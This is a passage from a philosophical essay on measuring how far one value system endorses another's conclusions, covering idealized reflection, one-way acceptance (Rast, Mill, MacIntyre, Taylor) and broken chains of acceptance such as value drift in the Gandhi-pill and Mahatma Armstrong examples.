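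Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995 by another route. Norlin (1995), in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out two arguments, one of which is that the ideal adviser may care about things that the actual person doesn't. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand fully how this affects them. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what her adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary self loves it.

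Rosati also argues that the adviser may be impossible. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn obtuseness each cultivate some sensibilities and stifle others, so an ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no person with her own preferences would remain. Norlin thinks this shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she can't exist.

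These arguments concern whole lives, but an endorser usually has to judge something narrower. Ben can reach a view on "killing this lamb for tonight's dinner is wrong" without living as a vegetarian. The arguments do apply to conclusions such as "a life of silent prayer is better than family life". The difficulty also grows with the grade of acceptance. To call Anna's way of life permissible, Ben has to understand it well enough to see whether anything is wrong with it. To call it better than his own, he has to compare the two lives, which Rosati thinks may be impossible.

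Sobel later became more hopeful. According to Bramble, he now suggests that it might be enough to compare a series of pairs of possible futures, rather than every life with every other. Perhaps each life could even be scored separately, by the share of the person's preferences it satisfies. Bramble remains as pessimistic as Sobel used to be. He asks how a person's preferences about her own life could carry authority if she knew little about the other lives she might have led. His doubt also applies to the lower grades, since someone raised in a closed community may call its rules permissible mainly because she has never seen any others.

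### Correcting mistakes by Ben's own standards

Reflection may not require full information. *Against utilitarianism*, gwern's summary of Sobel's 1994 argument, treats the requirement that the idealized judge never err as the vulnerable premise, because a judge who may make some mistakes doesn't have to live every life. gwern also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Norlin agrees about Rosati, whose arguments apply to knowing everything about one's options. Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing, since she describes good conditions for judgment as freedom from emotional distress and awareness of the available information.

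Even a modest condition on what counts as reflective acceptance needs a justification. David Enoch argued in 2005 that idealizing, such as asking what people would want if they were better informed, makes sense only when there is an independent truth to find. Charging a watch's battery is sensible because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, if things are good for people because people desire them, better-informed desires seem to have nothing to be more accurate about.

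Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a person can be accurate or inaccurate about what an option is really like. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between samples, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They need no view about which flavour ought to win, because these precautions only ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to the taste of toothpaste. Likewise, a person who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have. Correcting her picture of it lets her desire respond to what the marriage would really be like. Sobel notes that two well-known versions of the view require less than full information. Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and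 David Lewis only that she imagine the option accurately.

This suits endorsement well. If Ben says no because he misunderstands Anna's conclusion, he is rejecting something she never said. He should therefore know what she means, have the relevant facts right and be able to picture what living by her conclusion would involve. He doesn't need superhuman intelligence, and he needs to read the egoist novel only if it would teach him relevant facts about lambs.

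Reflection corrects fewer mistakes than it first appears to. Carlsmith lists eight people whose values seem to need idealizing. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot planted by aliens. Learning this would correct his mistake. The other seven cases are harder. Giovanni, for instance, believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. By his own standards, he must give up one of these beliefs, but those standards may not determine which one.

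Ben could easily be in Giovanni's position. Suppose he would put his dog through a painful operation to give it five more years, but also thinks that a lamb loses nothing important when it dies young. McMahan's argument about pets shows that these views are hard to reconcile. Ben can decide that the lamb's future matters, or that he has been sentimental about the dog. Only the first change brings him closer to Anna, but either would make him more consistent, and he could make either without holding any false beliefs.

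### When the idealized selves disagree

There may therefore be several reflective Bens, all equally well informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 discuss combining them by simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. They think this avoids the amnesia problems, since no member has to live more than one life. Someone still has to choose the members, though, and if most possible paths lead to madness, a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad".

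Carlsmith himself is more relaxed about the disagreement. Even if his idealized selves never fully converge, he expects few of them to want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. Where nearly all of them agree, he can reasonably defer to them despite their disagreements elsewhere. Similarly, parties who can't agree on a voting procedure can still all reject one under which everybody loses horribly. He adds that even perfect agreement wouldn't oblige him to obey. A friend of his was distressed to think that his ideal self might be a Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that produced it. Likewise, an endorsement score showing that Ben would accept seven of Anna's conclusions after reflection doesn't mean that he ought to accept them now.

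Partial agreement is something the measure can record. Imagine four versions of Ben who read the same books and hear the same arguments in different orders. Their verdicts, invented for the example, are as follows:

| Anna's conclusions | Ben 1 | Ben 2 | Ben 3 | Ben 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Buying this lamb is wrong" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Children should see how animals die before they eat them" | no | no | no | yes |
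| The other two, including "killing animals for food is always wrong" | no | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **0.7** | **0.7** | **0.7** | **0.7** |

All four versions have the same score, but they don't endorse the same seven conclusions. Every version endorses six of Anna's conclusions, and two more are each endorsed by at least one version. Ben therefore endorses 0.6 of her conclusions whatever the order, and could come to endorse 0.8. Publishing "0.7, range 0.6 to 0.8" shows a reader how much of the score depends on the route. Adding more versions can widen this range but never narrow it, so the number of versions has to be published too. If the researcher allowed every conceivable procedure, the range would run from 0 to 1.

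With human endorsers she can only approximate the table, because Ben can't unread the first book and start again with the second. She can recruit many people whose opinions are close to his and give them the same material in randomly chosen orders. If the groups' average scores differ by more than chance would explain, the order matters for people like Ben. Equal averages would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because groups can have the same score but reach different verdicts, so she should also compare their verdicts on each conclusion.

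## Why acceptance can run in one direction only

In the invented matrix for Anna, Ben and Carol, Ben endorses 0.7 of Anna's conclusions and Anna endorses only 0.4 of his. This gap could arise because Anna claimed less than Ben, because Ben cares less about the questions that divide them, because Ben wishes he had different values, or because Anna has experience that he lacks. The cause determines whether Ben's greater acceptance is a good reason to think Anna's view is the better one.

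### Breadth

Take two value systems that deal only with food. The strict one, S, has four conclusions: people may eat grain, vegetables, fruit and pulses. The permissive one, T, has ten. It allows the same four foods and also honey, milk, eggs, fish, poultry and red meat. Someone who judges by T accepts all four of S's conclusions, while someone who judges by S accepts only four of T's:

E(T→S) = 4/4 = 1

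E(S→T) = 4/10 = 0.4

The endorsement distance is therefore 0 from T to S and 0.6 from S to T. Each side accepts exactly what it already believes, so neither is more open-minded. As with containment, the gap comes from the lengths of the lists, and the ratio of the two scores is the ratio of those lengths, here 10/4 = 2.5.

The gap can disappear, depending on how S treats the other six foods. If S forbids them, its conclusions also include "eating fish is wrong" and five others like it. S then has ten conclusions, T accepts four of them, and the two scores are equal.

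| S's view of the other six foods | What the researcher does | E(T→S) | E(S→T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating them is wrong | Lists permissions and prohibitions | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Eating them is wrong | Lists only permissions | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unconvinced either way after reflection | Counts "unconvinced" as not accepting | 1 | 0.4 |
| No opinion | Leaves abstentions out | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the gap comes from a mistake in collecting the conclusions. It reflects a real difference only in the third row, where S is more cautious than T about what it asserts. Even there, the size of the gap depends on how finely the researcher divides T's claims. If she merged the last six permissions into "people may eat animal products", T would have five conclusions and S would accept 0.8 of them.

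Strictness can also make acceptance one-sided, regardless of the length of a list. Suppose the conclusions are about how to live, and accepting one means judging it permissible. A meat-eater usually accepts someone else's vegetarian diet, but a strict vegetarian may think eating meat is seriously wrong. If they share a kitchen, they will probably cook vegetarian food. The meat-eater's acceptance lasts only as long as the vegetarian's conclusion restricts the vegetarian alone. If the vegetarian concludes that everyone must live on plants, the meat-eater has as much reason to reject that conclusion as the vegetarian has to reject the meat-eater's.

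An endorser who says yes to nearly everybody will also produce lopsided scores, and a test has to estimate that habit separately.

### Importance

Two people can answer the same questions and still mind their differences unequally. Rast gives the example of John and Mary choosing a main dish. John ranks the dishes, from best to worst, as salad, goulash, pizza and steak, and Mary ranks them in the reverse order. If the restaurant has only pizza and steak left, the choice matters more to Mary, because these are her two favourites and John dislikes both.

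To measure this, Rast starts with Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places apart two people rank each item. He multiplies each difference by a weight that depends on how highly the person doing the comparing ranks the item. With four items, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, from the highest-ranked item to the lowest. In his worked example, John ranks items w, x, y and z as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and Mary ranks them as 2, 3, 1 and 4.

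| Item | John's rank | Mary's rank | Places apart | With John's weights | With Mary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| x | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| y | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| z | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4** | **11** | **13** |

The ordinary footrule gives 4 in both directions, while the weighted one gives 11 from John to Mary and 13 from Mary to John. Mary's distance is larger because of item y, which she ranks first and John ranks third. This adds 8 to her distance and only 4 to his. The disagreements about w and x add 2 more to John's distance than to Mary's, which offsets half of that difference.

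If John ranks an item j and Mary ranks it m, the item adds |j − m| × (5 − m) to her total and |j − m| × (5 − j) to his. Her share minus his is |j − m| × (j − m), which is the square of the number of places between their rankings, positive if she ranks the item higher and negative if she ranks it lower. Here the differences add up to 2² − 1² − 1² = 2, so Mary's total is larger by 2. In general, the larger distance is for the person who ranks one item much higher than the other person does, if they rank the other items each only a little lower.

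The restaurant example fails this test. Mary's and John's rankings are exact opposites, so the squares cancel and the weighted distance is 20 in both directions. Mary cares more than John about pizza versus steak, but John cares more than Mary, by the same amount, about salad versus goulash, so unequal stakes on a single question don't guarantee an unequal distance overall.

The asymmetry comes entirely from switching weights. The distance between the two rankings is 11 with John's weights and 13 with Mary's, whichever ranking comes first. Rast finds that the measure is also symmetric for any one outside observer, but that two observers who know all the same facts can disagree about who is close to whom. In his example, Homer thinks Mary is much further from John than from Bob, while Lisa thinks the two distances are nearly equal.

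These figures measure differences between rankings, which don't by themselves show whether one person would accept another's view. Suppose Anna cares a great deal about what the household eats and Ben hardly cares. He may accept "we should cook without meat at home" simply because the matter is unimportant to him, while she rejects "we should have lamb on Sundays". His acceptance counts if the required grade is "permissible", but not if it is "better than mine", because someone who doesn't care which view is adopted has no reason to call hers better.

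Rast thinks that some, but not all, disagreements about preferences look different from the two sides. To show that the effect is unavoidable, someone would have to argue that people always see others' preferences through their own priorities. He doubts that this argument can succeed, because anyone who wants an objective comparison can use an ordinary symmetric measure. He recommends the weighted measure when people care more about the top of their ranking than the bottom and there is no usable information about how strongly they prefer one item to another.

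Differences in rank do not always reflect importance. Rast imagines three politicians setting priorities after a terrorist attack. John's order is more security cameras, then rapid-response police, then destroying the group's finances, then a bigger intelligence budget. Mary swaps his last two items and Bob swaps his first two. The ordinary footrule puts both at a distance of 2 from John, but the weighted footrule puts Mary at 3 and Bob at 7. That seems right, since Mary ranks John's top two priorities as he does.

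The same three orderings can also apply to the earlier choice between sanctions, diplomatic pressure, a military threat and air strikes. John's distance is still 3 from Mary and 7 from Bob. But he and Mary now disagree about whether to threaten a country before bombing it, while he and Bob disagree only about sanctions and diplomacy, so John could reasonably feel closer to Bob. Rast's remedy is to choose the weights separately from the ranks. If John weights his four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two distances swap. Different people may still choose different weights, so the remedy doesn't restore symmetry.

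### Attitudes to change

People sometimes accept another value system because they wish it were their own. In a simple model of this, the holder of each value system rates every system, including their own. If V is the set of all value systems, the ratings are a function f from V × V to the real numbers, where f(v,w) is how desirable system w looks to someone who now holds v. Given a button that would permanently set their values, this person would choose a higher-rated system over a lower-rated one. People need not rate their own values highest. For example, someone may wish to be a vegan but lack the willpower.

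Leela and Morty both eat meat and both wish they were vegans. Suppose that each of them then becomes one. Leela is glad afterwards, but Morty regrets it. With invented ratings, their cases look like this:

| Who is rating | Meat-eating values | Vegan values |
|---|---|---|
| Leela before the change | 5 | 8 |
| Leela after the change | 3 | 9 |
| Morty before the change | 5 | 8 |
| Morty after the change | 7 | 4 |

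Scores can be meaningfully compared only within a row, because a 7 from Morty the vegan may not mean the same as a 7 from Morty the meat-eater.

Leela's acceptance runs in one direction. At the grade "better than mine", her earlier self accepts her later values, but her later self rejects the earlier ones. Morty's acceptance runs in both directions. Before he changes from meat-eater to vegan, he thinks the vegan's values are better than his, and afterwards he thinks the meat-eater's are better. Because each self endorses the other's values, the distance between them is zero in both directions, and he is dissatisfied with whichever values he has.

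The other two combinations are also possible. If someone dreads becoming a vegan and is glad afterwards, each self prefers its own values and rejects the other's. If he dreads the change and regrets it, acceptance again runs one way, this time in favour of the old values. A researcher has to ask both selves, because Leela and Morty have the same hopes beforehand, and gladness afterwards is compatible with both one-way acceptance and mutual rejection.

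The model gives each value system a single number, which leaves out the reasons for the rating. Morty may have decided that the arguments for veganism are bad, or he may miss eating with his friends. Only the first reason bears on whether the vegan's conclusions are true. The ratings also don't distinguish moral progress from brainwashing. A society that is eventually glad to have abolished slavery can have the same ratings as a prisoner who is grateful for his indoctrination. When many small, harmless-looking changes add up to a large one, the ratings don't show whether the overall change was good. To find that out, one has to look at what happened between the two sets of ratings.

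### People who know both sides

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought the judgments of people with wider experience should count for more. In *Utilitarianism*, he argues that, leaving quantity aside, people who know two pleasures and are equally capable of enjoying both should judge which is more valuable. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. When these judges disagree, Mill treats the majority's judgment as final.

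Mill has no doubt that people who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures would prefer the higher. He thinks hardly anyone would agree to become an animal in return for every pleasure an animal can have. He says it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side.

Socrates and the fool each prefer their own life and reject the other's, so a poll of the two would find no asymmetry. One-way acceptance appears only if the reflection procedure, R, gives both of them the experience they lack. Mill predicts that the fool would then change his mind and Socrates would not. The reflective score E_R(fool→Socrates) would rise from near 0 to near 1, while E_R(Socrates→fool) would stay near 0. This prediction assumes that one person can know both lives well enough to compare them, which Sobel and Rosati doubted.

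The test is also too narrow to measure endorsement. Mill applies it to pleasures and ways of life considered apart from their moral attributes and consequences. Someone who has spent ten years eating lamb and ten years without it can say which dinners were more enjoyable, but that doesn't settle whether it was wrong to kill the lambs.

Charles Taylor takes this objection further in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), arguing that people's preferences, even those of experienced people, cannot by themselves make something a moral goal. A man hopelessly addicted to smoking has no duty to smoke. If he stops wanting a strawberry ice cream, he no longer has a reason to eat it, but if he stopped caring about cruelty, we would think something had gone wrong with him. Taylor calls judgments like the one about cruelty "strong evaluation". On his account, to argue someone into a moral view, one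 has to show that it follows from what the person already regards as binding.

### Views that solve their rivals' problems

Taylor takes the main idea of his essay from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who thought that people always reason from within some tradition. *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012; first published in 1977) begins with ordinary people whose picture of their own lives collapses. For example, a man believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly, and then he is fired. He needs a new account of his situation, and a good one will also explain why he misread it before.

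MacIntyre thought that whole traditions can face such crises. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, his example is Thomas Aquinas, who knew both Augustinian theology and Aristotelian philosophy well. Aquinas saw that the two contradicted each other and that each revealed strengths and weaknesses in the other. When followers of a tradition can't solve a problem by its own standards, they may see that a rival tradition can. They then have a reason to accept the rival's answer, but the rival's followers have no matching reason to accept theirs.

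Taylor describes three ways an argument can work in only one direction. In the simplest, one side has a problem it already recognises. Aristotle's followers held that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and they looked for something in the air that might be pushing it. Galileo's successors dropped the assumption that continued motion needs a cause. They could then explain both the cannonball's flight and why it had puzzled the Aristotelians. Someone who moves from Aristotle's view to Galileo's can explain the change as a gain in understanding, but someone who moves back cannot.

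In other disputes, the two sides don't agree on what would count as success. Taylor says that scholars before Galileo wanted science to reveal a meaningful order and people's place in it, while modern science is meant to help people find their way about in the world and get things done. If the two sides had debated before either had any results, neither could have won. But everyone, including the older scholars, has some practical grasp of how things work. The older scholars allowed for such knowledge but expected it to remain a minor craft. Their view therefore couldn't explain the enormous success of the new science, while the new science had no comparable difficulty with the old.

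Taylor finds the same structure in the history of punishment. In the eighteenth century, crowds watched executioners torture a man to death for parricide. His pain mattered to them, but they believed that a terrible crime had upset the order of the world and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in that order, nothing outweighed the old concern about pain any longer. Taylor allows that there were other causes, some perhaps sinister.

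In the last kind of argument, moving from one view to the other corrects a mistake, so there is no need to compare results. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can do both. When he realises that people can, his doubt disappears. Pete, a teenager, screams at his parents because he half believes that the eldest child deserves more than the others. Once he puts the belief into words, he can't defend it, and he gives it up. Taylor thinks most everyday moral argument works this way. This kind of argument also provides a way to tell correction from indoctrination, which the table of ratings for Leela and Morty lacked, because a prisoner's gratitude for his indoctrination doesn't come from noticing his own confusion.

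Anna could argue this way with Ben, starting from the conflict between his views about his dog's operation and the lamb's early death. If she gets him to see that he has confused having no plans with having no future worth living for, he will move towards her view by correcting a mistake. Ben can do the same to Anna with the case of the starving hiker. Her own rule fails to explain why she doesn't blame the hiker, but a view that weighs the animal's interests against the person's does explain it. Each can therefore win an argument of Taylor's kind, but for a different conclusion. A pair of overall scores would not show this, even if one were much higher than the other.

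MacIntyre's critics doubt that such victories are as neutral as they seem. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) reports that several of them claim his theory fails to answer relativism, because it either conflicts with his own idea of rationality or depends on the standards of his particular tradition. The paper argues that they are wrong. In *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (2019), Lutz separates MacIntyre's account of how traditions compete from his allegiance to Aristotle and Aquinas. This helps MacIntyre's case, because a reader can accept that a tradition may lose by its own standards without accepting his opinion about which one has won.

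The measure requires only that weaker point. If Ben accepts Anna's answer because it solves a problem he already had, he accepts it by his own standards, regardless of anyone else's.

### Is the accepted view the better one?

Mill, MacIntyre and Taylor each give some conditional support to inferring the better view from one-way acceptance. Mill trusts only judges who know both sides. Taylor claims only that, whatever else turns out to be true, the new view is less mistaken than the old one. The new view may still be worse than a third, so even if Anna won a perfect victory over Ben, she would not know how her view compares with Carol's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nothing in MacIntyre's theory ensures that the superior tradition will prevail. It can do so only if its rivals take the challenge seriously and are willing to consider an answer from outside. Stubborn followers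 of an inferior view may therefore never accept the better one, and their low score would be evidence of stubbornness.

High scores can also mislead. Mill notes that many people are enthusiastic about everything noble when young but become lazy and selfish as they age. They have known both kinds of life and seem to have chosen the lower one. Mill argues that they lost the ability to enjoy the higher pleasures before they gave them up. He calls the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" and says people lose it if their work and company give them no chance to use it.

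Many people may well have lost the capacity to appreciate what they gave up, but dismissing their verdicts for this reason is dangerous, because the same reply can disqualify any witness who gives an unwelcome answer. The other side could use it against a monk who prefers prayer to feasting, since after thirty years in a monastery he may no longer be able to enjoy a feast. To use the reply fairly, a researcher needs evidence of the lost capacity that is independent of the verdict. Suppose two former vegetarians now accept all of Ben's conclusions. One can still describe exactly what used to trouble him about slaughter, and still feels it, but now thinks the arguments for vegetarianism fail. The other can't remember why slaughter troubled him. The second man's agreement is much weaker evidence for Ben's conclusions, and the researcher could have discovered his lost capacity before asking either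 man for a verdict.

People also adapt to what they can get. Mill says that some people take to inferior pleasures because they can't get any others, and something similar can happen with values. Members of a small minority learn the majority's outlook at school and at work, while most of the majority never learn theirs. By Mill's test, the minority are the better judges because they know both sides, but they also have the strongest reasons to come to accept the majority's conclusions. If they accept 80% of those conclusions and the majority accept 30% of theirs, the gap could reflect the merits of the majority's view or only the majority's power.

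Taylor faces this problem when he argues that doctrines of respect for every human being have strongly attracted people wherever they have appeared. He concedes that conquest can explain some of their spread, as with Islam in the Middle East and liberalism in the colonies, but he thinks it cannot explain the spread of Buddhism in India, Christianity around the Mediterranean or Islam in Indonesia. Such cases are the right kind of evidence, although a historian would have to judge how free of pressure those conversions were. The equivalent for a present-day score is to look for endorsers who have nothing to gain by agreeing.

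People can lose something by correcting a mistaken view. Taylor thinks that people who come to see their own culture as one among many understand the human condition better, but that they may also be unhappier and may lose something valuable that only an unquestioning life can provide. If he is right, a less mistaken view can be harder to live by. An endorser who says "hers is better" could therefore mean that her view is less mistaken or that it is easier to live by.

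The most serious objection is that a view can gain acceptance by claiming very little. Suppose Dora's only conclusion is that killing animals for food is sometimes wrong. Anna, who thinks it is always wrong, has to agree. Ben also agrees, because he objects to killing animals that have lived badly. Dora rejects Anna's "always", and she may reject much of what Ben says. Anna and Ben therefore endorse everything Dora concludes, while she endorses much less of what they conclude. If the accepted view were always the better one, Dora's view would be better than both of theirs, and she could keep that advantage by making her view even weaker.

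Anyone who accepts a strong claim and sees what follows from it must also accept the weaker claims it implies, but accepting a weak claim doesn't commit anyone to a stronger one. Dora's conclusion has one advantage over Anna's, since it can't be false if Anna's is true, provided that people do kill animals for food. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy meat. A fixed pool of specific statements solves this problem, because Dora then has to say whether it is wrong to kill this lamb for tonight's dinner, and Anna or Ben may reject either answer.

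## Why acceptance does not carry along a chain

Endorsement can break the triangle inequality as well as symmetry. A may endorse B's conclusions and B may endorse C's, while A rejects C's. Three sensible people who have all reflected carefully can produce this non-transitivity without any of them making a mistake.

### Limited tolerance

Suppose a 7-point scale shows how strictly parents think children should be brought up, from 1 (the child decides everything) to 7 (the parents decide everything). Parent A is at 2, B at 4 and C at 6, and each accepts only views within 2 points of their own. A accepts B's view and B accepts C's, but A rejects C's view because it is 4 points away. If each parent has just one conclusion, d(A,B) and d(B,C) are both 0, while d(A,C) is 1. This violates the triangle inequality, which requires d(A,C) to be no greater than d(A,B) + d(B,C).

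Distances on the scale add up: the 4 points from A to C are the 2 from A to B plus the 2 from B to C. Acceptance doesn't add up in this way, because a limit reduces each distance to a yes or a no. We can't tell from A's yes to B that B is at the very edge of what A can accept. From the two yeses, we can infer only that C is at most 4 points from A. In general, if everyone tolerates a gap of t points, the two ends of a chain of n yeses can be as much as n × t points apart.

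The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a similar structure in 1956, in which preference carries along a chain but indifference doesn't. A man prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Someone gives him 401 cups, ranging from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. He can't tell any cup from its neighbour, so he is indifferent between them, but he prefers the first cup to the last. Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. The man prefers x to y only if x is better by more than some fixed threshold.

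The arithmetic is the same as in Luce's example, although his drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, whereas A can see that B is stricter and doesn't mind. Widening the tolerance to 4 points would fix this chain, because A would then accept C. But at 6 points everybody would accept everybody, and the measure would no longer distinguish between them. The width of the range depends on the grade of acceptance, so the same three parents may form an unbroken chain at "tolerable" and a broken one at "permissible". Researchers have also measured this width in language models.

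### Uneven coverage

Chains can also break because one list of conclusions is much longer than another. Suppose party B has a programme of 100 conclusions, ten of which are about banning blood sports. Pressure group C holds those ten and no others. Voter A accepts the party's other 90 conclusions but rejects all ten on blood sports. The distances are:

d(A,B) = 10/100 = 0.1

d(B,C) = 0/10 = 0

d(A,C) = 10/10 = 1

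The voter is close to the party, and the party endorses everything the group wants, but the voter is as far from the group as anyone can be. This is because the ten conclusions the voter rejects make up only a tenth of the party's list but all of the group's. If the group had picked its ten conclusions at random from the party's list, the chance of picking exactly those ten would have been about one in 17 trillion. Real pressure groups tend to form around contentious subjects, so the pattern is much more likely than random choice would imply.

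The triangle inequality does hold if every value system accepts exactly what it concludes and all of them have equally many conclusions. To see why, take any conclusion of C's that A doesn't accept. If B holds it too, it is one of B's conclusions that A rejects, so it counts towards d(A,B). If B doesn't hold it, B doesn't accept it either, so it counts towards d(B,C). Every conclusion that contributes to d(A,C) therefore contributes to at least one of the other two distances. Since all the lists have the same length, dividing by that length gives

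d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C)

The proof fails if B accepts conclusions that it wouldn't have reached, as the tolerant parents do. One of C's conclusions can then be acceptable to B without being B's own, and count towards neither distance. If B's acceptance is that narrow but the lists differ in length, a weaker rule survives:

d(A,C) ≤ d(B,C) + d(A,B) × |Con(B)| / |Con(C)|

For the voter, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.1 × 100/10, which is 1, so the rule allows the largest distance there is.

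Giving every author the same pool of statements removes the differences in length but leaves tolerance, which distinguishes endorsement from shared opinion.

### Changing selves

The value systems in a chain may all belong to one person at different times. In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He accepts the same sum for a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody and could give the money to charity. He might be willing to take five of these pills and then stop, but the decision about the sixth falls to a man with 95% of his reluctance, who minds the next small loss less than the original Gandhi did. If every Gandhi accepts becoming up to 5% more murderous than he is, but no more, they go on taking pills until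 one of them goes on a killing spree.

This case resembles the parents' scale, but here each acceptance changes the person who makes the next decision. The three parents can live side by side for years without A moving any closer to C, whereas Gandhi's approval of each step takes him to the end of the chain. This is usually called value drift. The money also matters, because it lets Gandhi accept the bargain even if he thinks the 99% version's values are slightly worse than his own.

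Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary line that gains force because people treat it as the limit. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs a binding commitment because the 95% version would like to move the fence to 90%. The fence gives the original Gandhi's judgment of his later selves priority over the judgments of the selves in between.

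In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagines a series of selves who change their values for moral reasons rather than for payment. The first wants to value other people more. The second becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals, and the third extends equal concern to all sentient creatures. Since sentience has no clear boundary, the fourth includes all living things. Life has no clear boundary either, so the fifth decides to value all worthwhile things, and the sixth values everything. The seventh is horrified that animals eat each other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis. To Armstrong, this self's values gain no merit from having developed out of his own, and he wants his present values to prevail in any large conflict.

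Lukas Gloor replied to Armstrong's post that the first self shouldn't have a vote until he has gone through all the arguments. Gloor's example was an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasons would lead to rights for women. Another commenter wanted to let people outgrow their prejudices without drifting into horrifying values, and suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person and his improved self.

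Gloor's demand is already part of endorsement, which requires A to consider C's reasons before rejecting C's conclusion. If the reasons that moved each self also convince the first one, acceptance carries along the whole chain. But the first self may reasonably reject the last self's conclusion even after hearing all the reasons. Suppose each of the six steps from Armstrong 1 to Armstrong 7 has an 85% chance of being right if the earlier steps were right. The chance that all six are right is 0.85⁶, or about 38%. The first self therefore has good reason to reject the last self's conclusion, even though each self has good reason to take the next step.

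### Broken chains and cycles

In a cycle, A endorses B, B endorses C, and C endorses A. If all these endorsements are mutual, the three are in harmony. The puzzling kind of cycle is a one-way ring, in which nobody returns the endorsement they receive. Every one-way ring contains broken chains, since A endorses B and B endorses C but A doesn't endorse C. But a broken chain need not be part of a one-way ring. Among the three parents, for example, A and C reject each other.

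Limited tolerance on a shared scale can't produce a one-way ring, even if some people tolerate more than others. If A accepts B's view but B rejects A's, A must be more tolerant than B, because the gap between them is the same in both directions. In a one-way ring, A would have to be more tolerant than B, B more tolerant than C, and C more tolerant than A, which is impossible. Uneven coverage can't produce a ring either if everyone accepts only what they conclude themselves, because a one-way endorser then always has the longer list of conclusions. A one-way ring in an endorsement matrix is therefore a sign of something else, perhaps people who judge by different standards or a judge whose answers are partly random. A researcher can estimate how much of a matrix is cyclic by splitting it into a ranked part and a cyclic part.

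If a judge has to pick a winner from every pair, a broken chain in her preferences creates a cycle. Suppose she prefers x to y and y to z, but not x to z. She must then have picked z over x, so no ranking of the three fits her choices. Philosophers object to such preferences with the "money pump": a trader could charge her a little for each swap around the cycle until she holds what she started with and has less money. A broken chain of endorsement doesn't expose anyone to this, because the verdicts come from three different value systems, and each may be coherent.

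### Replacing a distance with the cheapest chain

A researcher who wants proper distances can make the triangle inequality hold by replacing d(A,C) with the total length of the shortest chain of steps from A to C, through any number of other value systems. Going via B can't be shorter, because the minimum already includes chains through B.

| Example | Direct distance from first to last | Cheapest chain |
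|---|---|---|
| The three parents | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Voter, party and pressure group | 1 | 0.1 + 0 = 0.1 |
| Original Gandhi and the murderer | 1 | 0 |

The repaired distances no longer show whether one value system would accept another, because the repair treats two systems as close whenever a chain of small, acceptable steps connects them. The voter rejects everything the pressure group stands for, yet ends up 0.1 away from it. The original Gandhi is at distance zero from a man he would abhor.

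It also makes the distance between two people depend on who else takes part in the study. If B drops out, the distance from parent A to parent C goes back from 0 to 1, although neither has changed their mind. Adding participants can reduce the distances between existing ones but can't increase them. With one parent at each of the seven points on the scale, all 42 distances would be 0.

For Anna, Ben and Carol, the repair would change only each person's distance from themselves. Their invented scores put Carol 0.2 from Ben, Ben 0.3 from Anna, and Carol 0.5 from Anna, so the detour through Ben is exactly as long as the direct route. The other distances between them also obey the triangle inequality. But the repair would set everyone's distance from themselves to zero, since a chain of no steps has length zero, and this would erase the fact that Anna rejects one of her own conclusions.

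The smallest total distance along a chain from A to C is still useful to someone worried about value drift, because it measures how easily a person could go from A's values to C's by steps that each look acceptable. It should be reported alongside the direct distance rather than replace it. For the voter, the two differ by 0.9, which is a reasonable measure of how far acceptance fails to carry along the chain.

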